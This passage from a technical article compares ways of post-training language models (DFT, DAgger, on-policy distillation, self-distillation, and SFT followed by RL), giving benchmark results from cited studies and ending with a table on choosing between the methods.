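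The mathematics results may reflect the quality of NuminaMath as much as the limits of SFT, since Ren and colleagues found that SFT on its terse solutions made a model worse. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) used ordinary SFT to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions to problems from a later version of NuminaMath. The model scored 90.0% on MATH-500, compared with 68.2% for DFT. The two tests had different limits on answer length, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but better demonstrations seem to help more than better weighting of poor ones.

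In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues avoided the problem of unfamiliar text by training the model on its own answers. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer 100,000 questions four times each and kept about 140,000 correct answers. Ordinary SFT on these answers gave an average score of 24.0 and DFT gave 35.4, while GRPO reached 32.0. SFT and DFT used the same data, so the difference between their scores comes from the loss function.

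DFT does worse than SFT when the correct answer is new to the model. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people asked online, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The model gives a low probability to the name or date it needs to learn, so DFT gives that token almost no weight. The same problem could occur with a new safety label. If a guard model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.01 for a new kind of harm, it would initially learn from the corrected label a hundredth as fast with DFT as with SFT.

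A token to which the model assigns a low probability may be noise, a difficult step or a new fact, and researchers disagree about how to weight such cases. According to Yu and colleagues' survey of SFT for reasoning, FLOW gives more weight to examples that are easy for the model, to limit forgetting, while BFT gives more weight to hard ones so that the model learns new knowledge. RankTuner also takes the model's certainty into account, and emphasises tokens that have a low probability because the model is confident in a different one.

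### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

DFT still trains on text that someone else wrote, so it doesn't show a model what to do after its own mistakes. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, was an early solution. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* sets out the procedure:

1. An expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
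2. The learner performs the task itself, and the software records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action it would have taken.
4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

Every round of DAgger uses ordinary supervised learning. In a racing game on a track with no barriers, a learner trained only on a human's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps it was given, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed a recovery. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learner imitating it got stuck whenever it ended up right against one. DAgger collected examples of being stuck, and the learner learned to get out.

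DAgger helps most when mistakes are reversible. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches, H the number of steps, and u the largest loss in points that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner then scores at most uHε points below the expert. With ε = 0.001, H = 100 and u = 5, that bound is 0.5 points. For plain imitation with the same error rate in the expert's situations, the bound is 10 points. If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, u is as large as H and DAgger's advantage disappears.

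DAgger helped less on a task that resembles text generation, in which a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. DAgger also needs an expert to label thousands of odd situations, which is expensive when the expert is a person.

### On-policy distillation

For a language model, a stronger model can take the expert's place through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes. In the version described in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article by the American AI company, each token then gets its own advantage:

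A_t = log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_student(y_t).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the advantage is +0.47 when the teacher gives it 0.8 and −2.30 when the teacher gives it 0.05. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, so scoring takes little compute, and training can use unfinished answers.

This feedback is much more detailed than a single reward for the whole answer. In one example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final number, because it followed from the text before it. GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same negative advantage.

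Alibaba compared this method with RL in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's written answers.

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 55.6 | – |
| After RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

With 64 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems, the starting model and the RL model each solved 27 problems (90.0%) at least once, and the distilled model solved 28 (93.3%).

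On-policy distillation has also needed less computation than further SFT, although both estimates depend on extrapolation. Thinking Machines used SFT on 400,000 prompts to bring Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. Reaching 70% with SFT alone would have taken around 2 million prompts if the earlier trend had held. Distillation needed about a ninth of the computation if the SFT answers already existed, and a thirtieth if the teacher still had to generate them. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) used a teacher from a different model family and estimated that distillation needed about 4% of the computation of further SFT.

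These savings aren't universal. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), distillation took about 16 hours on one GPU and RL took about 14. In *SOD* (2026), which trains small agents to use tools, distillation and RL each took two to three days, while SFT took a few hours.

The figures also leave out the computation needed to train the teacher. Thinking Machines reports that distilling an RL-trained model back into its own base model took a fiftieth to a hundredth of the computation that RL had taken, but the RL had to be run first. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a study that merged several specialist models into one. The merging stage took less than a fifth of the computation of a baseline that used RL in each subject, but training the specialists brought the total to 1.14 to 1.19 times the baseline's. Distillation therefore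 takes little computation to copy an ability once a suitable teacher exists.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from training on the student's own text. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* varied the source of the text and the direction of the KL separately. With 128-token training passages, all four combinations averaged between 55.3 and 55.5 on general multiple-choice tests. Short passages leave little room for mistakes to compound, so the difference could still be larger in long reasoning. Song and Zheng describe an experiment with artificial tasks that separated the two effects. Forward KL helped the student learn facts whoever wrote the text, while training on the student's own text helped it complete several steps in a row with either KL direction.

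Even a strong teacher can also give poor guidance after a student makes a strange mistake that the teacher would never have written. A method that scores only the sampled token can penalise a wrong token, but it gives the student little information about what to write instead if the student has almost no chance of sampling the right one.

Agents add another complication, because the teacher has to evaluate each action using exactly the context the student had. Song and Zheng give the example of an agent that compresses its memory as it works. If the training software restores the deleted text before the teacher evaluates an action, the teacher will be using context the student didn't have.

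On-policy distillation addresses the coverage problem directly, and it prepared Qiao and colleagues' ALFWorld agent for RL better than SFT did. But the agent still needed to learn from success and failure in the RL stage to do well.

### A model as its own teacher

A developer who has demonstrations but no stronger model can use the model itself as the teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an example answer in the prompt of one copy of the model and ask it to respond in its own way. A second copy gets only the question and writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the first copy.

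This works only if the model can use the example well. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tasks without examples and 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The prompted model also stayed closer to the original model than an SFT model did, with a KL of 0.68 nats compared with 1.26. Learning from the prompted model should therefore cause less forgetting, by the argument in *RL's Razor*.

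The results fit that expectation. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation it kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with SFT its earlier skills declined as soon as a new task began. A separate test used articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended:

| | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions |
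|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |

Answering indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, requires the new facts even though the questions don't ask for them outright. DFT struggled with unfamiliar facts, but here the teacher copy is given the answer, and the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. The right name can therefore gain probability even if the student would never have generated it.

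To test whether the improved teacher accounted for all of the gain over ordinary SFT, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on text the teacher copy had written. These students beat ordinary SFT but did worse than students that learned from their own attempts. Self-distillation also protected long reasoning when the demonstrations contained no chains of thought. On medical data of this kind, SFT cut the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7%.

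The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter model, because larger models make better use of examples in a prompt. It also had trouble teaching a model to reason at length if the model didn't already do so.

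An older version of a model can serve as the teacher too. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of 70% internal company documents and 30% chat. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company-knowledge score to 41%. A developer could alternate between training on new documents and distillation with every update.

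Ordinary SFT can still compete with on-policy distillation if its data are varied. Song and Zheng cite a study in which a model learned new facts in succession. On-policy distillation preserved earlier facts better than training on a teacher's fixed text, but SFT with varied examples preserved them better still.

### How much SFT before RL?

When a checker is available, developers usually run SFT first and then RL. SFT can teach the model a format that the checker can read and introduce behaviour that RL then makes more reliable. Without SFT first, RL failed completely in Chu and colleagues' text card game and almost completely for the Llama models in WebShop.

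In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much backtracking demonstrations should contain. They used a program to write solutions with a chosen number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good step, and trained models on them with SFT and then with RL. In Arc-1D, the easiest of the three puzzles, the model must work out how a row of cells changes. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's final accuracy in percent.

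| Wrong turns per demonstration | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 38.6 | 11.8 |
| One | 92.1 | 59.4 | 20.8 |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 89.3 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 91.4 | 31.4 | 28.0 |

More backtracking helped on harder puzzles, consistent with Wei and Kim's argument about dead ends, but too much hurt performance. The Sudoku results were erratic. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 28.9% with five wrong turns and zero with either one or ten. Extra wrong turns also make the demonstrations longer, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of backtracking and length.

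RL without SFT made no progress on Sudoku. Its reward stayed at 0.1, the credit Cai and colleagues gave for using the right format. On several other puzzles, even SFT on wrong solutions improved the later RL, which suggests that part of the benefit of SFT comes from the form of the reasoning.

SFT can also leave a model less suited to RL. If it makes the model's attempts too similar, more groups of rollouts will be entirely correct or entirely wrong, which gives GRPO no training signal. Yu and colleagues' survey reports that early SFT checkpoints often make better starting points than late ones, and that the best model after SFT isn't necessarily the best after RL. It describes a proposal to choose the checkpoint either by its loss on held-out data or by pass@k with a large k, since pass@k shows whether the model can still find a variety of solutions.

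The effect of SFT on later RL also depends on the starting model. The survey cites two studies of models that reason about images. In one, SFT helped later RL mainly when the base model was weak and could do harm when it was strong. In the other, SFT followed by RL, alternating between SFT and RL, and merging separately trained models could all do worse than RL alone.

Many researchers have tried to improve on the two-stage sequence by mixing SFT and RL in a single stage. Limozin and colleagues found that several of these methods appeared to succeed because of software errors in the SFT runs they were compared with. One error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch was too large to process at once and the optimiser ran on the CPU, only the first part of the batch affected the update. If the software split 64 examples into eight parts, it would ignore 56 of them. A second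 error gave short and long groups of answers the same weight.

Fixing both errors raised the average SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3 to 54.0 on six tests. On a slightly different set of mathematics tests, the corrected SFT model scored 52.2 before RL and 57.0 after it, compared with a reported 53.2 for the best mixed method. With Llama-3.1-8B, SFT followed by RL scored 43.7 and the best mixed method scored 21.5. Outside mathematics, one mixed method remained ahead, by 62.5 to 59.9. Other studies that used the same software and settings may also have underestimated SFT.

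RL still improved accuracy after the corrected SFT. On GPQA-Diamond, which wasn't part of the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 24.6% after SFT, about the same as guessing, and 40.6% after RL.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ mainly in what a developer has to supply:

| Method | Example answers | Teacher during training | Checker | Limits it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
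| DFT | Yes | No | No | Reasoning |
| DAgger | Yes, to start | An expert who labels situations | No | Coverage |
| On-policy distillation | Usually, to start | A stronger model | No | Reasoning and coverage |
| Self-distillation | Yes | The model itself, with an example in its prompt | No | Forgetting during updates, and some reasoning |
| SFT, then RL | Yes | No | Yes | Reasoning, and coverage in a suitable environment |

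Training an agent with any method except DFT also requires an environment for it to act in. A developer who has only a fixed set of examples can choose between DFT and self-distillation, and the results on new facts favour self-distillation if the model is large enough.

Self-distillation offers a way to add a rule for a new risk without losing older abilities. A developer could put the rule in the prompt of one copy of the model, the teacher, and train another copy to behave the same way without the rule in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on skills and facts, so we don't yet know how well it works for safety. The method also depends on the model following the rule when it is in the prompt. A guard like Qwen3Guard, which missed most violations even with the policy in its prompt, would need other training first.
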